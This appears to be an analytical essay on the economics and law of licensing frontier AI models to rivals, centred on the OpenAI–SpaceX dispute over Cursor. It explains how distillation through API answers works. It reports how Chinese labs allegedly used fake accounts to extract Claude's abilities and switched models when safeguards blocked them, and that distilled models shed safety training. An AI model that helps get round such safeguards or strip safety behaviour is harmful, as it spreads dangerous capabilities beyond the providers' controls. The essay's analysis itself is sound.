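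For AI, Gallini's argument is most plausible for hosted access with an effective output restriction, where the rival gets a working product but learns fairly little about how to make one. Choi's objection applies most strongly to training methods, which are the worst case for the leader because a rival buys them to learn how to build the next model.

The danger of being overtaken need not rule out a deal. In the example with the 5 percent chance, the rival's expected gain is also 250, so it could pay the leader for the risk in advance. Choi argues that the real obstacle is an incomplete contract, because much know-how is hard to define in writing. A licensor that has already collected a fixed fee could hand over an inferior version, and a court could not tell the difference. A royalty reduces this temptation because the licensor earns more when the transfer succeeds.

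Companies seem to favour royalties in practice. Choi cites a 1984 survey in which 39 percent of licences used a royalty alone, 46 percent combined a royalty with a fee, and only 13 percent used a fee alone. Another common protection is a *grant-back* clause, which requires the licensee to share its improvements with the licensor. Choi also cites an earlier study that found such clauses in 43 percent of agreements. A lab could ask for a grant-back when it licenses training methods, but it would have to find out what the rival had improved.

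Lin (1997), in *License to Be More Innovative*, proposed that a company comfortably ahead of its rivals may become complacent, so it could license its technology to give itself a reason to keep innovating. Lin shows that this can make a licence worthwhile even when it lowers the industry's current profits. This motive seems unlikely for the leading AI labs, which already have several close competitors.

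### Licensing a second supplier to reassure buyers

Some customers hesitate to rely on a single supplier because it could raise prices once they depend on it. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can sometimes earn more by inviting a competitor into its market, because competition commits it to lower prices later.

Suppose an AI system would be worth 100 a year to a hospital for two years, but the hospital must first spend 130 to rebuild its software around the system. The hospital knows that once it has spent the money, the supplier can charge the full 100 in the second year. It would then lose 30 even if the first year were free, so it doesn't buy. If a licensed competitor keeps the second-year price down to 20, the hospital will pay up to 50 in the first year. The original supplier then earns that first-year payment and some of the second-year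 sales, instead of nothing.

If the setup cost were only 60, the supplier would not need the competitor, because it could charge 40 in the first year and 100 in the second and the hospital would still break even. Farrell and Gallini likewise find that the commitment helps when setup costs are large and typically adds nothing when they are small.

Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) apply the idea to complex business software. They consider a company that opens its core technology to competitors, who then sell imperfect substitutes for its product.

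Giving a rival hosted access to a frontier lab's models would do little to reassure such buyers. A reseller that gets every token from the leader has to pass on the leader's price increases, and it loses the service if the leader cuts it off. An independent second supplier would need the weights and the right to set its own prices. Buyers can also protect themselves by making it easy to switch between competing labs' models. They therefore most need a licensed second supplier when one lab is far ahead, which is also when a fixed-fee licence costs that lab the most.

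### The case for keeping the best model

A lab might also decide not to sell its best model to anyone and use it only in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argued that this could become the best strategy for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whether a leading lab profits from selling to a competitor depends on the size of its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they can sell access at a high markup. If several are essentially tied, competition drives down the price of tokens, and the labs should earn their money from products built on the models. With a narrow lead, a lab may do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products that competitors cannot match with the previous generation. Big Technology described OpenAI and Anthropic as having a narrow lead over Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese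 open-weight developers.

The worked example suggests that even a small lead is worth licensing. When the rival's cost is 25, the leader earns 803 by refusing and 919 by licensing at a royalty of 5. But a small improvement in an AI model might make an unreliable product good enough that people will pay for it, and the first company to offer it could then win many customers before competitors catch up. A lab might also find it hard to charge rivals enough. If it sells to every software company at the same price and then enters their markets, most of its customers could become competitors. The case for withholding is plausible only if at least one of these is true. Big Technology offers more evidence for the second, since both labs already sell coding tools and other software.

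By keeping the model to itself, the lab would also lose sales to customers who do not compete with it. Big Technology expected such a move to "demolish" the labs' API revenue just as they were preparing to go public. It gave no figure, so it's hard to judge whether the products would earn enough to make up for the loss. A lab could avoid much of this loss by refusing only its closest competitors, if it could identify them.

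OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea in an interview quoted by Big Technology. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He later said on a podcast that it would not be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*. OpenAI has also argued in a public statement that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability.

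These statements do not commit OpenAI to supplying its rivals, since it could offer everyone its best model through ChatGPT and still refuse to let a competitor build a product on it. Within weeks of the interview, OpenAI announced that it planned to cut off Cursor, though individual developers would still be able to use its models there with their own API keys.

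## Can a rival be given access without being able to copy the model?

A rival with hosted access never receives the weights, but it can save the model's answers and train on them. Technical protections make this slower and more expensive, and a licence can make it a breach of contract. How well these measures work depends largely on whether the lab can find out what the rival does with the answers.

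### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model, the student, to get better at maths. It sends a set of problems to the teacher, the model it is copying from, and saves the answers. It then trains the student to produce similar answers, testing it on unseen problems before and after the training.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) followed these steps with 4,000 training answers. The student received only the questions and answers, never the teacher's weights, internal calculations or training data. The student predicts each answer one token at a time and receives a penalty of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Training adjusts the student to minimize the total penalty.

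A lab that distills its own model can also use the probabilities the model calculates for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give 95 percent to Canberra and 4 percent to Sydney. A student model can learn from these numbers which wrong answers are nearly right, which it can't learn from the word "Canberra" alone. Most frontier models do not reveal these probabilities to API customers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A rival with hosted access therefore gets poorer training data than a rival with readable weights.

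Distillation costs less than original research because the company copying the model doesn't pay for the failed experiments behind the teacher model's abilities. In *reinforcement learning*, for instance, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. A good teacher model supplies successful attempts from the start. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that distillation lets a competitor extract abilities that labs develop through reinforcement learning.

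The answers themselves are fairly cheap. At the $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2 million. The company also needs a reasonably good student and the computing power to train it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) says that the result depends partly on both the number of answers and the available computing power. (The Forum is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded.)

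### How much the student gains

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used text answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model, the teacher, to improve Qwen3-4B, the student, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and is trained on feedback on them, instead of only imitating the teacher's. The table gives the percentage of problems the student solved on a single attempt.

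| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths contest) | 24.2 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 20.8 | 58.8 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (maths contest) | 10.4 | 31.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (maths contest) | 7.1 | 41.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35.7 | 36.5 |

The student improved greatly at contest maths but hardly at all at science. This may be because a small model can learn to work through a problem in steps but picks up little new factual knowledge. Its scores on tests of health advice and instruction-following also rose by less than 2 points, though both were already above 80.

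The training method mattered a lot. With the same teacher and student, an earlier method called GAD raised the AIME 2024 score by only about 3 points.

These results may overstate how much mathematical ability came from the teacher. The starting scores appear to be for Qwen3-4B's "non-thinking" mode, in which it answers without reasoning at length first. So some of the gain could come from the student learning to write out more of its working, which it can already do in its "thinking" mode. The experiment is also weak evidence of what a rival lab would gain if its own model were nearly as good as the teacher.

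Anthropic studied distillation from its own models and said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it can bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than several Chinese labs had collected from Claude. The company didn't give test scores.

Distilled models seem to pick up little of their teacher's safety behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum says they learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training, and Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer, but neither organisation published measurements to support this. The claims must be partly true, because filters and account checks run outside the model, so a student model cannot learn them from the teacher's answers. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included refusals, but a company that collects answers for their usefulness has little reason to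 keep refusals.

Anthropic also says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that more efficient distillation could spread a teacher's undesirable behaviour to cheaper models, though it does not show this experimentally. A student model might therefore inherit some of the teacher's faults without the safeguards that limited them.

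### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had accused seven Chinese labs, and most of the figures it gave were much larger.

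| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
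| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Accused, no count |

Anthropic had already reported Alibaba to US senators in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) puts that first count at nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* gives the period as 22 April to 5 June. If Anthropic's counts were complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after that period. Either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic missed most of the traffic the first time, and both explanations would reflect poorly on Anthropic's monitoring that spring.

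The counts measure how much these labs used Claude, not how much their models learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Fox News reported that Anthropic could not precisely quantify the labs' gains from the first campaigns, although Klein called them "meaningful" and "substantial".

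In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions but not for the original R1.

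The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its report, and Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters in October. China's government rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Almost all the public evidence therefore comes from the accusers. Anthropic says other companies in the industry, which it did not name, saw the same actors on their own platforms and corroborated some of its findings.

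This suggests that competitors find a model's text answers valuable enough to collect millions of them. It is not direct evidence about licensees, because Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China and these labs had no licence.

### Musk's testimony about xAI

Elon Musk's testimony is more relevant to the deal with SpaceX. On 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, an OpenAI lawyer asked him whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. He answered, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," according to a New York Times report quoted by TechRound. He also said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

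OpenAI later wrote that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service, and added that xAI's own terms are similar. The quoted answers don't quite amount to that admission. Musk does not say in them which models xAI used, how many outputs it collected, or whether it had agreed to terms that forbade this. But it's hard to see how a company could train a competing model on OpenAI's outputs without violating OpenAI's standard terms.

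Reuters reported that Musk also told the court it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validation could mean comparing two models' test scores, which Anthropic also regards as standard practice, according to The Decoder. It could also mean having the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. Those grades are useful training data, so a licence should say whether the rival may use the model as a grader.

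### Sharing information about suspected copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Sharing information about suspicious accounts helps because each lab sees only the traffic to its own models. For example, a group of accounts might look like unrelated small customers to OpenAI until Anthropic traces the same group to one company. The labs can then respond faster, but they still can't see what anyone does with answers already collected. Antitrust law may also limit what competitors can agree to do.

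Cooperation between labs is useful partly because one lab's weak protections can undermine everyone else's. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distill cyber abilities from Claude Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 later became the most cyber-capable open-weight model that a US government centre had assessed.

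### Withholding the model's reasoning

Anthropic calls transcripts of a model's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation. They contain the steps the model wrote before its final answer. Earlier work cited in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trained student models on such transcripts to improve their reasoning. A licensor can keep the transcripts on its own servers and give the customer only a summary.

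Anthropic said on 12 October that new protections had cut how much reasoning text distillers extracted by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company says it does not know how long the protections will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

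The reduction also applies only to reasoning text, and a student model can learn a lot from final answers. In the Qwen experiment, the 41-point improvement on AIME 2024 came from the text that GPT-5.2 returned through its API. Withholding reasoning makes distillation less efficient, but a lab that sells access to its model still has to provide the final answers.

### Monitoring a licensed rival

Monitoring works best against customers who should not have an account. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive requests, aimed at a narrow set of abilities and spread across coordinated accounts. According to Clubic, it had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

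A licensed rival is harder to judge because it has a good reason to send millions of requests. Grok Build's customers will ask GPT models to write and debug code, and coding is one of the abilities that labs most want to distill. OpenAI might notice a batch of artificial test problems, but it could not tell from the traffic alone whether SpaceX deleted the models' answers or saved them for training.

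Stricter filters also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic says its filter has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that applies to each request, a coding tool that sends 10 million legitimate requests a day could have up to 10,000 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including ones that produced no answer. A rival with its own models would probably refuse a contract on those terms, or at least ask for an exception.

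The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This makes some sense against a fraudulent account, but a paying partner needs to know that its customers are getting the product it bought. According to the launch announcement for Claude Fable, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic instead sends requests it flags as distillation to a weaker model and tells the user. The essay objects that the announcement left out another set of safeguards, which concerned frontier model development. A licence could avoid such disputes by stating when the licensor may restrict or change the model's answers.

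### Separate teams and audits

The licence can also require the rival to keep its product staff apart from the people who train its models. At SpaceX, the engineers who run Grok Build could handle GPT's answers, but the engineers who train Grok could not open them. This would mainly prevent casual copying, where someone finds a collection of good answers and adds it to the training data without asking a lawyer.

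Such a rule can't stop people from talking to each other, and both teams report to the same managers. It also has to cover what Grok Build learns about its customers, which could help the Grok team even if the team never saw any of GPT's answers. An output restriction may not clearly cover this information, because it comes from the customers' own requests and choices.

With an audit, the licensor doesn't have to take the rival's word that it is following these rules. An auditor could check who opened the saved answers, when the rival deleted them, and what went into each training run. Staff who wanted to break the rules would then also have to falsify records, which is a serious deterrent in a company with many employees and a lot to lose. The auditor should be independent, since neither lab would want a competitor to inspect its training data.

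Still, an auditor can only examine the records and systems it knows about. Testing the finished model also would not settle whether the rival copied, because the public web contains a lot of text by GPT and Claude, and a model could pick up some of their habits from it without anyone breaking a contract.

### Ending access

A rival can keep using a student model after the contract ends, so termination mainly protects the licensor's future models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If competitors want the latest version this much, the threat of losing access to it should deter them somewhat from copying.

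A licensor can use this threat without cutting the rival off completely. In its August notice to SpaceX, OpenAI said it would keep serving existing models to Cursor until the proposed shutoff date but would not supply new ones.

The threat of termination is stronger against a licensee than against an anonymous account holder, because a company like SpaceX would also disappoint its own paying customers if it lost access. The threat weakens as the rival's models improve. To terminate, the licensor must also discover a breach, or suspect one strongly enough to give up the revenue.

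### Are output restrictions fair and enforceable?

Some critics think the leading labs are hypocritical to complain about distillation. Computer Weekly noted that many people have accused these labs of training on others' data without permission, and Tom's Hardware mentioned pirated books and scraped articles. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cited a report that Thinking Machines, a US lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

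The cases differ because a customer who distills Claude has usually accepted terms that forbid it, while a lab that scraped a public web page may have accepted none. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so its licence may well have allowed what Thinking Machines did. But an author whose pirated book ended up in a training set never agreed to that use, and deserves more sympathy than a company that was at least paid for its answers. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the labs are defending a general principle about other people's work, but a weaker reason for a rival to ignore a contract it has signed.

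It is uncertain whether courts would enforce an output restriction. The argument for enforcement is that the customer accepted the restriction in exchange for access. This argument is more convincing for a negotiated licence, where both companies' lawyers have read every clause, than for standard terms that a user clicks through.

Copyright probably does not help the labs much. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a model's raw answers may have no protection, and under both labs' standard terms the customer owns them anyway. When authors sue AI companies, the companies argue that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and a distiller could make the same argument against them.

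A contract that forbids copying the model binds only the parties that agreed to it, so a company that obtained the model's answers from someone else may not be in breach. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a state-law contract claim if the claim is really an attempt to control copying, and courts disagree about when this applies.

Even if the lab wins on these points, it still has to show how much it lost. A student model learns from many sources, so it is hard to tell what share of its later revenue came from a particular set of answers. The companies could agree in advance on a fixed payment for a breach, but US courts may refuse to enforce it if the amount looks more like a punishment than a reasonable estimate of the harm.

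## Why did OpenAI and SpaceX reach an agreement?

Neither company has explained in detail why OpenAI gave up its plan to leave Cursor. OpenAI credited technical progress and stronger protections, but didn't describe either. The other explanations are guesses, though some are reasonable.

### From the takeover to the new agreement

In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and it closed the purchase on 14 August. Developers liked Cursor partly because it let them choose between models from competing labs. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), the takeover raised fears that OpenAI and Anthropic would withdraw their models.

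Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice under the contract's change-of-control clause, which allowed it to leave after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, 76 days away, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. In the meantime, Cursor would not get new models, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and cited Musk's testimony about xAI. Twitter and xAI now both belonged to SpaceX. Neither example involved Cursor, and OpenAI praised Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together, so the worry was about what the new owner might do. OpenAI added that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them. Engadget's *OpenAI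 will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) noted that OpenAI had recently slowed Astra's development over cybersecurity concerns.

Musk responded, "I couldn't care less," Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said he was sorry about the decision and that his team was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

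On 12 November OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, but did not say for how long. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. In a video that day, Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on letting users choose their model, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The two companies announced their agreement on 2 December. Reuters (2026) reported that the GPT-6 models it covers include Astra and Sol 6.2. SpaceX ended up with more than Cursor had in August, because it also got the new models that OpenAI had said it would withhold.

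OpenAI said it was improving its own safeguards, in addition to the stronger protections in the agreement. In a post quoted by Constantin, it thanked both teams for "important technical progress" that made the arrangement possible. The companies did not disclose the price, the text of the protections or what the technical progress was. The protections could be a filter, a limit on how long SpaceX keeps the answers, a right to audit, or just a stricter clause in the contract. As Clubic pointed out, outsiders cannot tell what would prevent another dispute over the terms of service.

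All of this concerns hosted access, and neither company announced that SpaceX would receive any weights or training methods.

### What each side could do without a deal

SpaceX's bargaining position looked strong because it seemed able to manage without a deal. "OpenAI models serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic," Truell wrote the day after the notice. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude, which was already the favourite of Cursor's users.

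The 5 percent figure probably understates how much SpaceX stood to lose. Truell was negotiating at the time, so he had a reason to make OpenAI look dispensable. Engadget reported his figure as 5 percent of customers, which is a different measure. If every customer sent one request in twenty to a GPT model, OpenAI would handle 5 percent of the traffic but serve all the customers. Some people may choose a tool because it offers every leading model, even if they mostly use one. The figure also predates Astra's release.

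SpaceX had its own Grok models, but xAI relied on Claude in January, which suggests that Grok could not yet replace the leading models for coding. Cursor had released its own coding model, Composer 2, in March. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Composer 2 cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 per input token and a sixth as much per output token. These are good results for a cheap model, but Cursor designed the test, and GPT-6 has since replaced GPT-5.4.

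Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and admitted this only after Moonshot's employees noticed. Composer 2 therefore also depended partly on another lab, but SpaceX could keep running a model like this whatever OpenAI decided.

OpenAI could try to keep Cursor's users after leaving Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that they could still use OpenAI's models inside the editor by installing a Codex extension or entering their own OpenAI API key.

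The API key was a limited substitute. It worked for chat and for agents that users ran in the editor, but not for autocomplete, background agents, scheduled automations or the command-line tool. Developers also had to pay for it separately, because a ChatGPT subscription does not include API credits. Developers who strongly preferred GPT would put up with this, but many others would presumably switch to Claude or another model on the menu.

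This option also does not quite fit OpenAI's stated reason for leaving. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would collect its models' answers, this option would not have removed that risk, because the answers would still have appeared inside SpaceX's software. OpenAI might reply that each of these users would have had a contract with OpenAI, and that SpaceX would have seen far fewer answers.

Both companies could manage without a deal, but SpaceX would have a gap in a product it had just bought for $60 billion, and OpenAI would lose a popular place to sell its models while Anthropic sold more of its own there.

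### An invented bargain

An example shows why two companies in this position might fail to agree in August but reach a deal in December. Suppose access to the seller's model is worth 60 more to the buyer than access to the next-best model, and costs the seller 10 to supply. If the buyer copied the model by distillation, the seller would lose 300.

If the seller thinks there is a 20 percent chance of copying, its expected loss from copying is 60 (20 percent of 300). Supplying the model costs another 10, so the seller needs a price of at least 70. The buyer will pay no more than 60, so no price is acceptable to both.

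If the chance of copying is only 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 15, and the seller would accept as little as 25. Any price between 25 and 60 then leaves both sides better off. If they split the gain of 35 evenly, the price is 42.5.

At a 20 percent risk, the seller can't solve the problem by charging more. An honest buyer won't pay more than 60, but a buyer that plans to copy the model would, because it gets more out of the deal. Raising the price above 60 would therefore leave only buyers that plan to copy the model.

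The deal becomes possible once the risk falls below about 17 percent, as long as the protections are affordable. Cutting the risk from 20 to 5 percent reduces the expected loss by 45, but the two companies should spend at most 35 on it, because the seller can avoid the whole loss for free by refusing to deal.

Other changes can also make or break the bargain:

| Situation | Lowest price the seller accepts | Highest price the buyer pays | Price with an even split |
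|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of copying | 70 | 60 | No deal |
| 5% chance of copying | 25 | 60 | 42.5 |
| 5%, and the seller would earn 12 from the same users without a deal | 37 | 60 | 48.5 |
| 5%, and the buyer's other models improve, so access is worth only 30 | 25 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 20%, but a better model makes access worth 80 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 20%, but the seller would recover 200 in half the cases of copying | 50 | 60 | 55 |

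In the last row, the seller accepts the same risk of copying because it expects to recover 20 on average (half of 20 percent of 200). An honest buyer would agree to this clause because it does not expect to pay. A stricter contract can therefore make a deal possible without any technical progress, if the seller can detect copying and a court will enforce the payment.

The row with the better model could describe Astra, which would add more value to Grok Build than the GPT models available in August. But copying a better model also does more damage. If the loss from copying rose from 300 to 400, the seller would need 90, and the deal would fail again.

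OpenAI's explanation therefore makes sense, because a company can refuse to supply a rival and then agree a few months later without trusting the rival's owner any more than before. But the example uses invented numbers, and several of its rows lead to a deal, so it can't show which of these changes, if any, happened between OpenAI and SpaceX.

### How well the explanations fit

OpenAI's account is at least consistent. The company complained in August that SpaceX might break OpenAI's terms, and in December it announced protections against that. The open-ended extension in November also fits this account, since the two teams may have needed more time to build something.

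However, OpenAI needed to give an explanation like this whatever its real reasons were. It had told the public that it could not trust SpaceX, so three months later it could hardly give lost revenue as its reason for returning. The protections probably reduced the risk of copying but did not remove it, because a licensee can still save the answers it receives.

The news site TechCrunch suggested other possible reasons, which Clubic summarised. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid a lot for. SpaceX might also hope to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. TechCrunch presented these as hypotheses, and Clubic said nothing confirmed them.

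The revenue explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI presumably wanted revenue in August too. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had expected most of Cursor's GPT users to switch to Codex and then found that they didn't. There is no public evidence about how many switched.

The notice may have been partly a negotiating move. OpenAI had a limited time to use the change-of-control clause. If it had missed the deadline while discussing new protections, it would have lost its easiest way out of the contract and much of its leverage. So it had a good reason to give notice even if it hoped to stay. This would explain why OpenAI chose the latest possible date and why talks began almost at once. However, this is an inference from the timing, and OpenAI presented the decision as real.

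### The lawsuit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

Musk's companies were suing OpenAI throughout these negotiations. X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court on 25 August 2025. X Corp and xAI are now part of SpaceX, and xAI has become SpaceX Super Intelligence.

X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the agreement that put ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's X Corp and xAI Drop Grok Monopoly Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), they said in their complaint that ChatGPT had at least 80 percent of the AI chatbot market and Grok only a few percent. They argued that the agreement was exclusive and gave OpenAI billions of prompts from iPhone users that no competitor could get. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store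 rankings, and asked for billions of dollars in damages. In November 2025, the judge rejected Apple and OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

Apple left the case on 14 September 2026 after reaching a confidential settlement. Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claims against Apple "with prejudice", which means X and SpaceX cannot bring them again. Their claims against OpenAI remained.

OpenAI wanted to see the settlement because its defence is that its agreement with Apple never stopped Apple from working with other chatbot makers. If Apple had just agreed to work with Musk's companies, that might help prove it. OpenAI told the court that the terms could significantly affect its defence, TheWrap reported. Pittman ordered the settling parties to show him the document privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The court then ruled that OpenAI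 could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported. The ruling is a weak sign that the settlement contains little about exclusivity, but it doesn't show what Apple gave, if anything.

OpenAI has also asked Pittman to decide the case in its favour without a trial. X and SpaceX replied that a jury should decide whether the agreement was exclusive and how far it shut out competitors (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). Pittman had not ruled by late November. He had postponed the jury trial by 60 days, to 15 March 2027, and told the parties to expect it to last no more than three or four days (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*).

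### Did the lawsuit help SpaceX get a deal?

A lawsuit can be useful in a negotiation even if the claimant will probably lose. Suppose SpaceX had a 10 percent chance of winning 1,000, and a trial would cost each side 20. On average, OpenAI would lose 120 by going to trial and SpaceX would gain 80, so any settlement between 80 and 120 would leave both better off.

OpenAI could pay part of a settlement in access to its models. In the earlier bargain with a 5 percent risk, access costs the seller 25 but is worth 60 to the buyer, so it is a cheaper way to pay than cash. If OpenAI supplied its models for free and added a payment of between 20 and 95, both sides would still prefer this to a trial. Someone who saw only the access contract would conclude that OpenAI had negotiated very badly. The undisclosed price therefore matters for judging whether the December agreement was an ordinary sale.

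There is no public evidence that SpaceX gave up the lawsuit in exchange for access. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the suit, and both sides had named their lead trial lawyers only weeks earlier. If SpaceX had agreed to such a trade, it would normally have asked the court to dismiss the case.

Musk's recent losses in court also limit the threat. In May, a California jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit mission. In June, a federal judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI had taken its trade secrets, according to The American Bazaar's *Judge dismisses Musk’s xAI lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Texas case has gone further than the trade-secret claim did, so OpenAI can't ignore it, but OpenAI has little reason to give up much to end it.

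The suit may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. In March, OpenAI's lawyers will have to persuade a jury that the company did not shut Musk's chatbot out of the iPhone. This might be harder if OpenAI had recently cut off a coding tool that Musk's company owned. The judge might not have let the jury hear much about the cutoff, since the coding tool belongs to a different market and OpenAI had given a reason for leaving. But supplying SpaceX is safer for OpenAI with the trial approaching.

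### Intel and AMD in 2009

Intel and AMD, the two main makers of processors for personal computers, settled a similar dispute with a deal that did include technology rights. AMD sued Intel in 2005, accusing it of paying computer makers to avoid AMD's chips. Intel denied breaking the law.

Intel and AMD also disagreed about patents. An earlier contract let each company use the other's patents, and AMD needed Intel's to make processors that ran the same software as Intel's processors. In 2009 AMD moved its factories into a separate company, now called GlobalFoundries. Intel said this broke the contract because the new company had no right to use Intel's patents.

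Intel and AMD settled all their disputes at once in November 2009. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion, and the companies signed a new five-year cross-licence that let each use the other's patents. The new terms also let AMD use outside factories to make its chips. Intel agreed not to use certain sales practices, such as paying customers to buy only from Intel. In return, AMD dropped its lawsuits and withdrew its complaints to regulators.

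AMD received permission to use Intel's inventions, but not Intel's chip designs or manufacturing methods, so it still had to design its own processors. SpaceX's arrangement with OpenAI is almost the opposite, because SpaceX's customers can use a finished product, but only while OpenAI keeps supplying it.

### Buying peace and buying off a challenger

A settlement can end a dispute while leaving both companies to compete, and Intel's deal with AMD mostly did so. AMD gained cash, a more secure right to sell its chips and some protection from the practices it had complained about. The deal clearly did not stop AMD from competing, since years later it took a large amount of server processor business from Intel. The settlement probably deserves only a little of the credit for that.

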